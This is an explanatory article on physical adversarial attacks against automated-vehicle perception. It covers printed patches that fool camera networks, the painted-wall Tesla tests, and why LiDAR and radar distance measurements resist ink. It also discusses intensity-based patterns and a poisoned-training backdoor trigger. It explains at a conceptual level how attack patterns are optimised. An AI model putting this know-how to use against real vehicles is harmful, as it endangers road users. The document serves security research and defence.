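# Why LiDAR and Radar Resist Printed Patterns That Fool Colour Cameras, and Where That Resistance Ends

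## What a printed adversarial pattern does to a camera

Automated vehicles and the driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars sense the road with some mix of cameras, LiDAR and radar. A camera records the light that reaches it from a scene as a grid of coloured pixels. Engineers call LiDAR (light detection and ranging) and radar active range sensors because they emit their own signal, laser light for LiDAR and radio waves for radar, and work out distance from its echo. They output a point cloud, which is a set of points with three-dimensional positions.

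Neural networks trained on labelled images turn the camera's pixels into a list of vehicles, people, signs and lanes. An adversarial pattern is a printed or painted design that an attacker computes to make such a network give a wrong output. An injection attack makes a sensor report something that is not there, while a removal attack makes a real object disappear from its output.

The stand-alone adversarial sticker dates from a 2017 paper by Tom Brown and colleagues. Other researchers put graffiti-like stickers on traffic signs, and others used a patch on the road surface to make lane-centring software steer off course. These papers showed that a print could work against a particular model. Whether prints work against cars on sale is a separate question, and the best-known public test of a camera-only car used a picture, which is simpler than a computed pattern.

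### The painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall that his crew had painted to match the road, the sky and the surroundings. The Tesla, which relies on cameras, went through without braking. A Lexus test vehicle from the LiDAR company Luminar stopped in front of the wall, as George reported in *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (2025).

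The Tesla was running Autopilot at 40 mph. Tarita (2025), in *A Cartoonish Crash Test Raises Real Questions About Tesla's Autopilot*, points out that Autopilot is a Level 2 feature, which requires the driver to stay engaged, and that Rober did not test Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced software. The wall was the last of several tests. According to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot drives into Wile E Coyote fake road wall* (2025), the Model Y stopped for a child-sized mannequin that was standing still, moving or behind blinding lights, but hit it in fog and in heavy rain. The LiDAR car detected the mannequin every time.

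The video has obvious flaws as an experiment. Neither George nor Hawkins, in *Mark Rober's Tesla video was more than a little weird*, says how many runs there were. Hawkins notes that Autopilot comes on at 39 mph in the published video and at 42 mph in footage Rober released later, which suggests more than one take. Luminar lent the Lexus (without payment, Rober says) and for a time promoted the video on its website. The cartoon-shaped hole in the wall looks pre-cut. More fundamentally, the two cars differed in maker, software and much else besides the sensor, so the comparison cannot show that the sensor alone made the difference. Running the Lexus with its LiDAR switched off would have helped isolate the sensor's effect.

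Rober's unedited footage shows Autopilot engaged a few seconds before the crash and switching off just before impact; some viewers had doubted it was on at all. NDTV reported his statement that it cut out 17 frames before the wall, with his feet off the pedals. The switch-off matters less than people made out, because the car was already too close to stop. At 24 frames a second, the slowest rate in common use for video, 17 frames last 0.7 seconds, and a car at 40 mph covers about 13 metres in that time. Hard braking from 40 mph takes roughly 20 metres on a dry road.

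A week later another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test on a closed course with FSD on. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes multiple runs in a Model Y with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer and FSD version 12.5.4.2, in which Paul had to brake manually each time. A Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 and FSD 13 stopped by itself on every run. Carscoops adds that the Model Y detected the wall only when it was inches away, and that the car's ultrasonic parking sensors may have been responsible for that detection.

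Paul's two results are more informative than the original because the carmaker and the wall stayed the same while the cameras, computer and software changed. They show that a car without a range sensor for the road ahead can avoid being fooled by a painted wall. They don't show which of the three changes made the difference, or whether the Cybertruck's software worked out the wall's distance or detected a giveaway, such as an edge or the truck Paul had parked behind the wall to hold it up.

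### How a camera image forms

Each pixel of a camera sensor counts photons. A filter over the pixel passes mainly red, green or blue light, and the camera's processor fills in the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. For one colour band *c*, the value is roughly

$$I_c = k \int E(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,S_c(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

Here *E* is the ambient light falling on the surface at wavelength *λ*, and *R* is the surface's reflectance, the share of that light it reflects. *S<sub>c</sub>* is the combined sensitivity of filter and sensor in that band, and *k* combines exposure time, lens and viewing angle. Ink changes only *R*, but under given lighting that is enough for someone with a colour printer to set the three values of nearly every pixel the print covers.

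In clear air, a pixel's brightness does not depend on the distance to the surface. A surface twice as far away sends a quarter as much light into the lens from each square centimetre, but each pixel covers four times as many square centimetres, so the two effects cancel. A pixel's position in the image gives the direction to the surface but not the distance. A point *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead lands at the image position *fX/Z*, where *f* is the focal length of the lens, and any other point with the same ratio lands in the same place.

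A road edge 2 metres to the side and 100 metres ahead appears 0.02*f* from the centre of the image, where *f* is the camera's focal length. So does a dab of paint 0.4 metres to the side on a wall 20 metres ahead. If the paint also has the right colour, the two pixels are identical, and no processing of that single image can tell them apart. Software that estimates depth from one camera therefore relies on learned regularities, such as the usual size of a car or the way lane markings converge, which a competent painter can copy.

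The match breaks when the car moves. After it drives 10 metres forward, the real road edge, now 90 metres away, shifts to 0.022*f*, while the dab of paint, now 10 metres away, shifts to 0.04*f*. A system that compares frames can use this difference to detect the wall, if its software is designed to. Two cameras side by side provide similar evidence at a single instant, though the software must still match features between the two images by their appearance. In every case the camera system infers distance from appearance, whereas LiDAR measures it by timing an echo.

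The inference can fail without an attacker. In 2016 a Tesla driver died when Autopilot did not detect a truck trailer crossing the road. According to Tarita, the system mistook the trailer's bright white surface for open sky.

### How an attacker computes a pattern

An attacker computes an adversarial pattern with the same kind of optimisation used to train a neural network. In training, an optimiser adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

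The attacker chooses a target output, such as "no person" or "speed limit 80", and a loss that falls as the model's output approaches that target. The attacker then pastes a starting pattern, which can be random noise, into a photograph of the scene and runs the model. Backpropagation, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel of the pattern slightly redder or darker would lower the loss, and by how much. The attacker shifts all the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process many times. A pattern of 200 by 200 pixels in three colours has 120,000 adjustable values. Testing them one by one would take 120,000 runs of the model for each step, but computing the gradient for all of them takes only about as much computation as a few runs.

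A pattern from this procedure works on the one photograph it came from, and usually fails on paper. The car approaches, the sheet tilts, a cloud passes, and every pixel value changes. Anish Athalye and colleagues set out the standard remedy in 2018, which is to minimise the average loss over many simulated conditions:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L\big(f(A(x,\delta,t)),\,y^{*}\big)\big]$$

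The pattern is *δ*, the vision model is *f* (not the focal length here), and *y\** is the target output. The function *A* places the pattern in a scene *x* after a random change *t* of viewpoint, distance and lighting. Averaging over *t* leaves only the pixel changes that help produce *y\** from most angles.

Liu, Liu and colleagues explain in *L-HAWK*, a paper from the 2025 NDSS security conference, that a printed patch is limited in where it can sit and which colours a printer can reproduce. It can differ from the original image by any amount, however, unlike the faint pixel noise of purely digital attacks.

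The attacker needs a copy of the model to compute gradients through it. Car makers do not release theirs, so attackers usually compute the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the car's. Imperfect transfer probably explains much of the gap between laboratory results and results on real cars.

### Changing a label and changing a distance

Rober's wall was a faithful picture of a road, not an adversarial pattern in this sense, because nobody computed it against Tesla's network. It worked because one image is compatible with many arrangements of surfaces, as explained above, and it might fool a human driver too, at least briefly. A pattern that fools a sign classifier depends on the quirks of a trained model. People still recognise a stop sign with odd stickers on it, while the network outputs a different sign.

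Researchers have also computed patterns against depth estimation. *SwitchPatch* (2025) surveys this work alongside attacks on classifiers, such as RP2, which used graffiti-like patches to push a traffic-sign classifier towards a label of the attacker's choosing. The depth attacks it describes target networks that estimate depth from a single camera, and one uses a patch that lies on the road surface, apart from the obstacle whose depth it corrupts. The paper also covers attacks that briefly showed pictures of objects to a Tesla and to the Mobileye 630, a commercial driver-assistance unit. Like the wall, those attacks needed only a recognisable image.

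A range sensor measures distance directly, so it contradicts the camera when a picture or pattern corrupts its depth estimate. If a pattern instead makes the camera misread a sign, the range sensor can confirm that a flat plate stands at the roadside, but this does not correct the label.

### Printed patterns against commercial systems

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at NDSS in 2025, tested printed attacks from the academic literature against the traffic-sign recognition of four commercial car models. It covered 30 test combinations, with three runs each. The attacks had no effect in 28 combinations and succeeded in every run of the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successful combinations targeted the STOP-sign function of the same car.

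A fixed print defeated a function on a commercially available car every time, but an attacker who picked a car and a published attack at random would most likely have failed. Each combination was tested only three times, and zero successes in three attempts is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 63%. The pooled figure is more reliable than the figure for any single combination, but it describes only these four cars and the software they had at the time.

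The study attributes part of the shortfall to what it calls spatial memorisation. Once a commercial system has recognised a sign, it keeps that result until the car has passed the sign's position, even if later frames do not confirm it. Suppose the approach to a sign lasts 40 camera frames and a pattern suppresses detection in 95% of them. If frames were independent, the chance of suppressing all 40 would be 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%. The real figure would be higher because consecutive frames resemble each other, but a removal attack that works in nearly every frame can still fail on the road. Memorisation helps an injection attack, because a false sign that registers briefly stays registered.

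Research detectors have no memory of earlier frames unless someone adds it, and printed patterns still work very well against them. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a car approached a stationary pedestrian at about 7 km/h. When the pedestrian wore a blank sheet of paper, the detector found them with a confidence above 0.9. When they wore an A4 adversarial pattern on the chest, it missed them completely. The paper scores patches by how long the person stays undetected, which is more relevant to a driver than the number of frames. These conditions were easy for the attack, though. With a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a typical order of magnitude, an A4 sheet is about 21 pixels wide at 10 metres and 5 pixels wide at 40, where little of the pattern's detail remains. A car at 50 km/h needs to detect the pedestrian well before the pattern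 is large enough in the image to affect the detector.

Attacks with higher success rates at longer range tend to need more than a printed pattern. Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 91.9% at 50 metres, but their patch works only when the attacker also shines a laser into the car's camera.

Newer work tests driving systems built on large multimodal models, which take in images and produce text or driving decisions. *PhysPatch* (2025) tested patches on such models, including commercial ones, through their public interfaces. It used 1,000 still images, one from the start of each driving scene. None of the commercial models was a driving product, and still images don't test the effects of motion or memory. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) examines patch attacks on driving systems that combine vision and language. Making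 patches transfer from one model to another is still a research goal, as the title of *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) indicates.

Traffic signs remain the more immediate risk. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies patterns that a recognition system accepts as genuine signs while people notice nothing wrong. These are injection attacks, which spatial memorisation helps. Some of the researchers were also on the team that tested the four commercial cars.

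## Why printed colour does not change the distance a LiDAR measures

Every camera attack described so far works by changing how much red, green and blue light reaches the pixels. A LiDAR emits its own light, in one narrow band that people cannot see, and measures distance by timing the light's return. Ink can make the returning light weaker or stronger, but it cannot change how far the light travels.

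### From pulse to point

Most car LiDARs emit near-infrared light at 905 nanometres (nm), a little beyond the red end of the visible range at about 700 nm. In *MIRAGE*, a paper on attacks against LiDAR object detectors, Parsons and Li (2026) also mention units at 865 and 940 nm and a more expensive class at 1,550 nm.

The laser fires a pulse that lasts a few nanoseconds. The light travels until it meets a surface and scatters, and a tiny part of it returns through the sensor's lens to a detector, which turns it into a voltage. *Full-Waveform Modeling for Time-of-Flight Measurements based on Arrival Time of Photons* (2022) describes two usual ways of timing this echo. In one, a comparator registers the moment when the voltage crosses a threshold, and a time-to-digital converter, in effect a very fast stopwatch, gives the delay. In the other, a converter samples the whole signal and software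 finds the pulse in it. Either way, the distance is

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time of flight, the delay between sending the pulse and receiving its echo. The factor of two accounts for the light travelling out and back. Light covers about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, so the echo from a wall 20 metres away arrives after about 133 nanoseconds. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres, so a sensor accurate to a few centimetres has to time its echoes to a fraction of a nanosecond.

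The sensor also needs a direction. It fires its pulses at predetermined vertical and horizontal angles, as Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, so the direction of each echo follows from the direction of the shot. With a horizontal angle *θ* and a vertical angle *ε*, the point is

$$(x, y, z) = d\,(\cos\varepsilon\cos\theta,\ \cos\varepsilon\sin\theta,\ \sin\varepsilon)$$

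Colour appears in neither formula, and the sensor measures the distance separately for each shot. The Velodyne VLP-16, a 16-beam model used in several of the studies below, does this about 300,000 times a second. Each point has three coordinates and a fourth number, the intensity, which measures the strength of the echo. A surface's reflectance shows up in the intensity.

### What reflectance does to the echo

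Suppose that a matt surface catches the whole beam. It sends back a share *ρ* of the power *P*<sub>0</sub> that reaches it, where *ρ* is its reflectance at the laser's wavelength. A matt surface scatters this light in all directions in front of it, most strongly along the perpendicular. If the beam arrives at an angle *α* to the perpendicular, the power going back towards the sensor is *ρP*<sub>0</sub> cos *α*/π per unit of solid angle. A lens of area *A* at distance *d* covers a solid angle of *A*/*d*². The received power is therefore

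$$P_r = \eta\,P_0\,\frac{\rho\cos\alpha}{\pi}\,\frac{A}{d^2}$$

with *η* standing for losses in the optics and the air. For a lens of 10 square centimetres and a white wall 20 metres away that reflects 80% of the light, the lens collects roughly six ten-millionths of what the laser sent out, before losses.

The relation is an idealisation. *Off-Road LiDAR Intensity Based Semantic Segmentation* (2024), which used intensity to distinguish types of terrain, found that real intensities depart from the inverse-square law at short range, and it applied the law only to points more than 6 metres away.

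Reflectance does affect whether the sensor detects an echo at all. Suppose a LiDAR can just detect a target of 80% reflectance at 200 metres. A 10% target returns an eighth as much light from the same distance, and echo strength falls with the square of distance, so the LiDAR can detect it only out to 200/√8, or about 71 metres. At 20 metres, the echo from the 80% target is 100 times as strong as the weakest detectable echo, and the echo from the 10% target is 12.5 times as strong. Both arrive after 133 nanoseconds, so the sensor reports 20 metres for each.

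Dark surfaces can therefore shorten the warning a car gets. *Unsettled Topics Concerning Coating Detection by LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles* reports that dark car coatings can absorb up to 95% of LiDAR light. At 5% reflectance, the sensor in the example would reach only 50 metres, but a car braking hard from 120 km/h needs about 80 metres to stop. An attacker can exploit this weakness with absorbing cloth, but the sensor would then miss points rather than place them at the wrong distance.

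Lötscher, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces*, measured both effects on a small LiDAR for indoor robots, using matt white and matt black plastic tubes. The sensor reached its specified maximum of 10 metres on the white tube but only 3 metres on the black one. Its average error on the black tube stayed low and roughly constant within those 3 metres. On the white tube the error stayed below 5 centimetres up to 8.5 metres and then grew sharply, so a sensor near the limit of its range can return wrong distances as well as missing readings. They then drove a model racing car round a track that was half black and half white. The car averaged 7.729 seconds a lap with LiDAR alone and 7.686 with a depth camera filling the gaps, a difference of about half a percent. However, the track was small, and the car never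 needed to detect a wall from far away.

### Measured distances to coloured surfaces

The most direct way to test whether colour changes the distance a LiDAR measures is to hang sheets of different colours in the same place and measure the distance to each. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017) did this in *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception*, using black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, yellow and purple paper about 2.4 metres from two 16-beam LiDARs, a RoboSense RS-LiDAR and the VLP-16.

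| Sensor | Black | Other seven colours | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-LiDAR | 2437.9 mm | 2457.1 to 2460.7 mm | 22.8 mm |
| VLP-16 | 2436.1 mm | 2434.9 to 2436.8 mm | 1.9 mm |

Wang and colleagues give the maximum difference for the VLP-16 as 0.1 mm, which does not agree with the means they list. On the RS-LiDAR, readings for the seven sheets other than black differ by 3.6 mm. That sensor's reading of a fixed white wall fell by more than 5 mm in the first 15 minutes after it was switched on, so differences of that size between colours mean little. The black sheet read about 2 cm shorter than the rest, and the maker claims an accuracy of 2 cm for the device. Black did not stand out on the VLP-16.

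The test was limited to matt paper, a short distance and strong echoes. Later tests have added other sensors and materials. *Characterization and calibration of multiple 2D laser scanners* placed coloured card 4 metres from three scanners and found that their readings of red card were very close to those of the bare brown table. *Non-Repetitive Scanning LiDAR Sensor for Robust 3D Point Cloud Registration* compared white cloth, concrete and metal, and found that the distances varied little, although the metal returned many more points. Surveyors' instruments can detect smaller effects. *The Influence of Target Properties on the Accuracy of Reflectorless Distance Measurements* reports average errors of 1.7 millimetres on dark samples and 0.7 millimetres on bright ones, a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter for a car.

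*An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* reports a road test that followed two cars of the same model, one black and one white, along a straight road in Nevada at night, at distances of up to 100 metres. The white car's intensity was about 10% higher up to 80 metres, and beyond that the difference almost disappeared. The number of points on the two cars was nearly the same at every distance.

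That 10% is surprisingly small. If the black paint had absorbed 95% of the laser light and the white paint 20%, the received-power relation would predict a sixteenfold difference. Number plates and lamps, which both cars share, may have supplied many of the strong returns, and the sensor's intensity scale may not be linear. The black paint may also have been fairly bright at the laser's wavelength, as surfaces that look black can be.

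### Why a colour print can be nearly blank at 905 nm

A surface looks black when it absorbs light between roughly 400 and 700 nm, but it may not absorb light at 905 nm. Photons at 905 nm carry less energy than visible ones, and many dyes do not absorb them, so the light passes through the coloured layer and reflects off the material beneath. Carbon pigment, the usual black in laser toner, absorbs both visible and 905 nm light.

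Marshall, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Characterization of the Reflectivity of Various Black Materials*, measured how much black materials reflect between 250 and 2,500 nm. They wanted to suppress stray light inside astronomical instruments, where builders had long used whatever looked black. Black construction paper was unsuitable beyond 600 nm, and black permanent marker was unsuitable except at very blue wavelengths. Black anodising, the standard finish inside such instruments, was quite reflective beyond 700 nm, and in most cases more reflective than undyed anodising. Most of the commercial materials made to suppress stray light stayed dark across the whole range.

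Plastics behave the same way. *Ubiquitous Metadata* (2024) describes a black-looking 3D-printing plastic that passes about 45% of near-infrared light through a one-millimetre sample, but only 0 to 15% of visible light. Ordinary black plastic of the same type blocks both, though the two plastics look much alike to a person and to a colour camera.

Even extreme blackness in visible light does not show whether a surface is dark to a LiDAR. *How Dark is Dark?* (Filip and Vávra, 2026) compared ultra-black materials, including an acrylic paint said to absorb up to 99.4% of visible light, but its camera covered only 380 to 700 nm, which excludes the near infrared. Parsons and Li write that the same brand's standard black paint transmits near-infrared light and so would not hide an object from a LiDAR.

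Paint makers use this transparency to make dark coatings that LiDAR can detect. *Synthesis of LiDAR-Detectable True Black Core/Shell Nanomaterial* describes the conventional method, which puts a white layer under a dark organic pigment. The pigment absorbs visible light but lets the laser light through to the white layer, which reflects it back. Finding a car finish's reflectance for LiDAR requires measuring it at the laser's wavelength. *Updating "Angle-dependent spectral reflectance material dataset"* provides such measurements at 945 nm for glossy and matt vehicle varnish in ten colours and four greys.

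The tube experiment shows how far a visible-light measurement can mislead. Lötscher and colleagues measured the reflectivity of their two tubes with a red laser at 632.8 nm, and averaged over the two polarisations they tested, white came out about 3.5 times as reflective as black. By the square-root rule the LiDAR should then have reached at least 5.4 metres on the black tube. It reached 3, which implies a ratio of at least 11 at the wavelength the sensor used. (Their detector also caught the light reflected in one direction, whereas the LiDAR depends on light scattered straight back, so wavelength may not be the whole explanation.)

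Wang and colleagues found that the six coloured papers returned similar intensities on both LiDARs, while black paper returned clearly lower intensity than white. An adversarial pattern from a colour printer would probably lose most of its detail in LiDAR intensity too. At 905 nm the cyan, magenta and yellow inks may all reflect about as much light as bare paper, leaving only the areas printed with carbon black visible.

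### When echo strength shifts the distance

The time of flight does not depend on reflectance, but the measurement of it can, because the electronics record a pulse when its sloping front edge crosses a threshold. A strong pulse rises more steeply than a weak one, so it crosses the threshold earlier. *Dead Time Compensation for High-Flux Ranging* (2018) describes this effect, which engineers call range walk.

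To estimate the size of this effect, suppose the pulse rises linearly to its peak in 3 nanoseconds. In the earlier example at 20 metres, the 80% target's echo peaks at 100 times the threshold and crosses it after 0.03 nanoseconds, while the 10% target's echo peaks at 12.5 times the threshold and crosses it after 0.24 nanoseconds. The 0.21-nanosecond difference corresponds to about 3 centimetres of range. At 71 metres, the dark target's echo barely reaches the threshold at its peak, so the delay grows to the full 3 nanoseconds, or 45 centimetres.

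Those figures apply without any correction for the effect, but a LiDAR can estimate the correction from the strength of the echo. *Real-Time Walk Error Compensation Method Using Echo Signal Magnitude Measurement* tested such a correction outdoors with two targets, one that reflected 99% of the light at 905 nm and one that reflected 11%. The targets stood in the same plane, at about 10, 30 and then 62 metres, and the scanner located both correctly at every distance.

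Range walk should make a LiDAR overestimate the distance to dark surfaces, yet the RS-LiDAR underestimated the distance to the black paper. A correction that overshoots for weak echoes would produce this error, but so might something else about the sensor. Wang and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

The correction works less well for very strong echoes. Once an echo saturates the detector, any stronger echo gives the same reading. *Spline Sketches* (2022) shows that this makes a correction based on intensity alone ambiguous. The paper proposes using the width of the recorded pulse instead, because it keeps changing over the full range of reflectances.

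Road signs are the everyday case, because their retroreflective sheeting sends light back towards the source, whereas a matt surface scatters it in all directions. *VisionSIM* (2026) recorded a retroreflective stop sign with a LiDAR whose detectors respond to single photons. After each detection, such a detector is blind for about 11 nanoseconds, equivalent to 1.6 metres of range. When the echo is very strong, the detector nearly always fires on the first photons and misses the rest, which makes the sign appear too close and its measured intensity too low. Some of the light also scatters inside the lens and housing, producing false detections around the sign, an effect known as glare or blooming.

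Visible colour hardly matters even for retroreflectors. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026), a study of glare removal, tried yellow, red, orange and white retroreflectors and found the effect of colour negligible, though it did not run a systematic comparison. Size mattered much more, because every pixel a retroreflector covers adds to the glare in neighbouring pixels. Performance also varies a good deal between sensors. *LIBRE* (2020), which compared a range of LiDAR models on the same targets, found that some performed poorly on highly reflective targets at close range.

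Fog is the other condition in which reflectance affects distance. Droplets in front of the target reflect light that competes with the target's echo. In *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), with targets at 15 metres, the range error was larger for surfaces of lower reflectance. As the fog thinned, the sensor detected a board with 90% reflectance before two darker ones. A dark print on a light background could therefore cause distance errors in fog, but so would any dark object, and the attacker could not control the weather.

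### Intensity as a route for patterns

An attacker who cannot move the points might still change their intensity, which many neural networks that detect objects in point clouds take as an input. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) notes that KITTI and nuScenes, two of the most widely used driving datasets, store intensity beside the coordinates of every point. A pattern painted in materials with different infrared reflectance would reach the network through intensity, much as a printed pattern reaches a camera network through colour.

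Such a pattern could alter far fewer values than one aimed at a camera. At 10 metres, a camera with the focal length used earlier covers an A4 sheet with about 21 by 30 pixels, or nearly 1,900 colour values. The VLP-16's beams are 2 degrees apart vertically, or 35 centimetres at that distance, so at most one beam crosses the sheet. With points 0.2 degrees apart horizontally, that beam records about six points, each with one intensity value. A denser sensor with points 0.1 degrees apart in both directions would record about 200. For a LiDAR to record a detailed pattern, the sheet would have to be much larger or much closer.

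Some LiDAR sensors report intensity in a form that is useful to an attacker. The VLP-16's manufacturer says its intensity values are factory-calibrated against reference targets and do not depend on distance. *Radiometric fingerprinting of object surfaces using mobile laser scanning* (2026) tested this claim in the laboratory with strips reflecting between 4.3% and 90% of the light. If the calibration holds, a patch keeps roughly the same intensity as the car approaches, whereas a printed pattern's appearance to a camera changes with cloud cover.

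The nearest thing to a physical demonstration is a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears. *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) used a flat surface with high near-infrared reflectance as the trigger. It altered 15% of the training examples, then tested the trained models on about 500 recordings of a real car carrying the trigger. The attack's score measures how far the detector's box around the car shrinks. On a model that combines camera and LiDAR, the highly reflective surface scored 95.9%, while similar-looking paper stickers without the reflective coating scored between 46% and 51%.

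This shows that reflectance outside the visible range can change a detector's output on real recordings, but intensity explains only part of the result. The paper stickers still achieved about half the effect. When Chaturvedi and colleagues trained with triggers that had no simulated intensity, the score was still 81.6%, so much of the effect must come from the patch's shape and position. A bare aluminium trigger scored 37%, lower than its paper copy, probably because shiny metal reflects most of the pulse away from the sensor. Above all, the attack needs a model trained on poisoned data, so we can infer little from it about a network trained on clean data.

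Parsons and Li also studied a backdoor, but only by adding points to recorded scans. They optimised the positions of those points with intensity held fixed, and left optimising both together to future work. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* calls the reflectivity of adversarial objects underexplored and sets intensity to zero in all its tests. A painted infrared pattern that fools an untampered LiDAR detector on the road therefore appears to remain possible but undemonstrated.

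Setting intensity to zero would also work as a defence, but it would remove information that, as the same paper notes, can help a network classify objects. A milder option is to train the network on disturbed values. *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) did this for a network that labels every point in a scan, altering the intensities of car points within a fixed limit, and then tested it on scans whose intensities had changed while the points stayed in place. Differences between sensors probably give some protection too, because the distribution of intensity values varies considerably between LiDAR models, so a pattern computed for one may not work on another.

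### What a LiDAR can report about a sign

LiDAR is good at finding traffic signs. United States rules require retroreflective sheeting on street signs, so they return a stronger signal than almost everything around them. Parsons and Li note that signs appear as saturated patches throughout the KITTI dataset. *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (Neel, Darwesh and colleagues, 2019) describes a campus shuttle that used this intensity to detect signs. Its software kept only the strong returns and checked that they lay close together on a flat surface facing the vehicle. It detected signs from up to 20 metres away, and reliably from 10 metres.

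The shuttle's VLP-16 LiDAR could detect a sign but not identify its type. At 9.2 metres, a stop sign produced 44 points, and its outline appeared as a hexagon instead of an octagon because the sensor's beams were too far apart to trace the corners. A denser sensor would recover the octagon, which is enough to identify a stop sign in the United States, but speed limit signs for 30 and 80 have the same outline. Neel and colleagues concluded that the shuttle needed a camera to classify signs.

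An attacker can also exploit a detector's reliance on intensity without having to fool a neural network. Opaque paper pasted over the sign's sheeting would block the strong return, so a detector that keeps only strong returns might drop the sign, even though the LiDAR would still detect a flat plate at the right distance. A small pattern that leaves most of the sheeting exposed would not hide the sign from such a detector, but the car would still need its camera to read the number on the sign.

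## Why printed colour does not change what a radar measures

Most car radars operate between 76 and 81 gigahertz (GHz), where the wavelength is about 4 millimetres, more than 4,000 times that of a 905 nm LiDAR laser. Ink therefore affects a radar's distance measurement even less than a LiDAR's. Other factors determine whether the radar detects the object behind the ink and whether the car brakes for it, and radar does worse than LiDAR on several of them.

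### Distance from a difference in frequency

The LiDARs described above time a short pulse. Most car radars instead transmit continuously while raising the frequency at a steady rate, a method known as frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar. Iovescu and Rao (2020), in *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors*, describe the sequence. The radar transmits a sweep, also known as a chirp, and an object reflects it. The echo arrives after a delay *t* = 2*R*/*c*, where *R* is the distance, and by then the transmitter has reached a higher frequency. A component called a mixer combines the echo with the outgoing signal and produces a tone whose frequency is the difference between the two. This beat frequency is

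$$f = S\,t = \frac{2SR}{c}$$

where *S* is the slope of the sweep, the rate at which its frequency rises. Typical slopes are tens of megahertz (MHz) per microsecond, according to Graff and Humphreys (2023), in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*. Take a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond and a target 20 metres away. The echo returns after 133 nanoseconds, as it did for the LiDAR, and in that time the sweep rises by 4 MHz. The radar measures a 4 MHz tone and converts it to 20 metres. A target at 40 metres would produce 8 MHz.

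Several objects produce several tones at once, and a Fourier transform separates them into peaks, one for each distance. It can separate two tones only if their frequencies differ by at least one divided by the duration of the sweep. Converted to distance, that limit is the range resolution

$$\Delta R = \frac{c}{2B}$$

where *B* is the bandwidth, the span of frequencies that the sweep covers. As *SpINRv2* (2025) points out, neither the duration of the sweep nor its starting frequency matters. A bandwidth of 1 GHz gives 15 centimetres, and 4 GHz gives 3.75. Objects closer together than this merge into one peak, although the radar can locate a single object more finely from the exact position of its peak.

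### Speed and direction from phase

With a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond, a 1 GHz sweep lasts about 33 microseconds. A car approaching at 20 metres per second moves only 0.67 millimetres in that time, which changes the beat frequency by 133 hertz. The radar cannot resolve tones less than 30,000 hertz apart, so this shift is far too small to show up as a change in distance.

The phase of the tone, meaning its position within a cycle, changes much more. The round trip has become 1.33 millimetres shorter, about a third of a wavelength, so the phase moves by roughly 120 degrees. The radar compares the phase across many sweeps and computes the speed along the line of sight:

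$$v = \frac{\lambda\,\Delta\phi}{4\pi T}$$

Here *λ* is the wavelength, Δ*φ* is the phase change and *T* is the time from one sweep to the next. Phase repeats after a full cycle, so speeds above *λ*/4*T*, about 29 metres per second in this example, are ambiguous. Shorter sweeps raise the limit.

A radar also measures direction from phase, by comparing the echo's phase between antennas. An echo from one side travels slightly further to reach the far antenna. Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, derive the angle from this extra distance, which is *l* sin *θ* for antennas a distance *l* apart and an object at an angle *θ* off centre. With antennas half a wavelength apart, an object 10 degrees off centre gives a phase difference of about 31 degrees.

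The radar separates two objects at the same distance and speed only if their directions differ enough. *CARRADA Dataset* (2020), a set of recordings from a camera and a 77 GHz radar, gives the limit as

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\lambda}{N\,l\,\cos\theta}$$

for *N* receiving antennas. At half-wavelength spacing this comes to 2/*N* radians straight ahead, or about 14 degrees for eight antennas. The dataset lists an angle resolution of 0.70 degrees for its radar, but that is probably the step between successive outputs of the Fourier transform, since 180 degrees divided by 256 is 0.70. Separating objects 0.70 degrees apart would take about 160 antennas.

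### What a layer of ink does to the echo

A 77 GHz radar has a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres. A printed ink film might be 10 micrometres thick, which is about 11 wavelengths of a LiDAR's laser light but only 1/390 of a radar wavelength. Waves travel more slowly in ink than in air, so with a refractive index of 1.7, crossing the film twice is equivalent to crossing at most 35 micrometres of air, or 0.9% of a radar wavelength.

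In the example at 20 metres, that extra path would change the 4 MHz beat frequency by less than 4 hertz. It would also shift the phase by about 3 degrees. That shift would be the same in every sweep and, for a distant object, at every antenna, so it cancels out when the radar calculates speed and direction.

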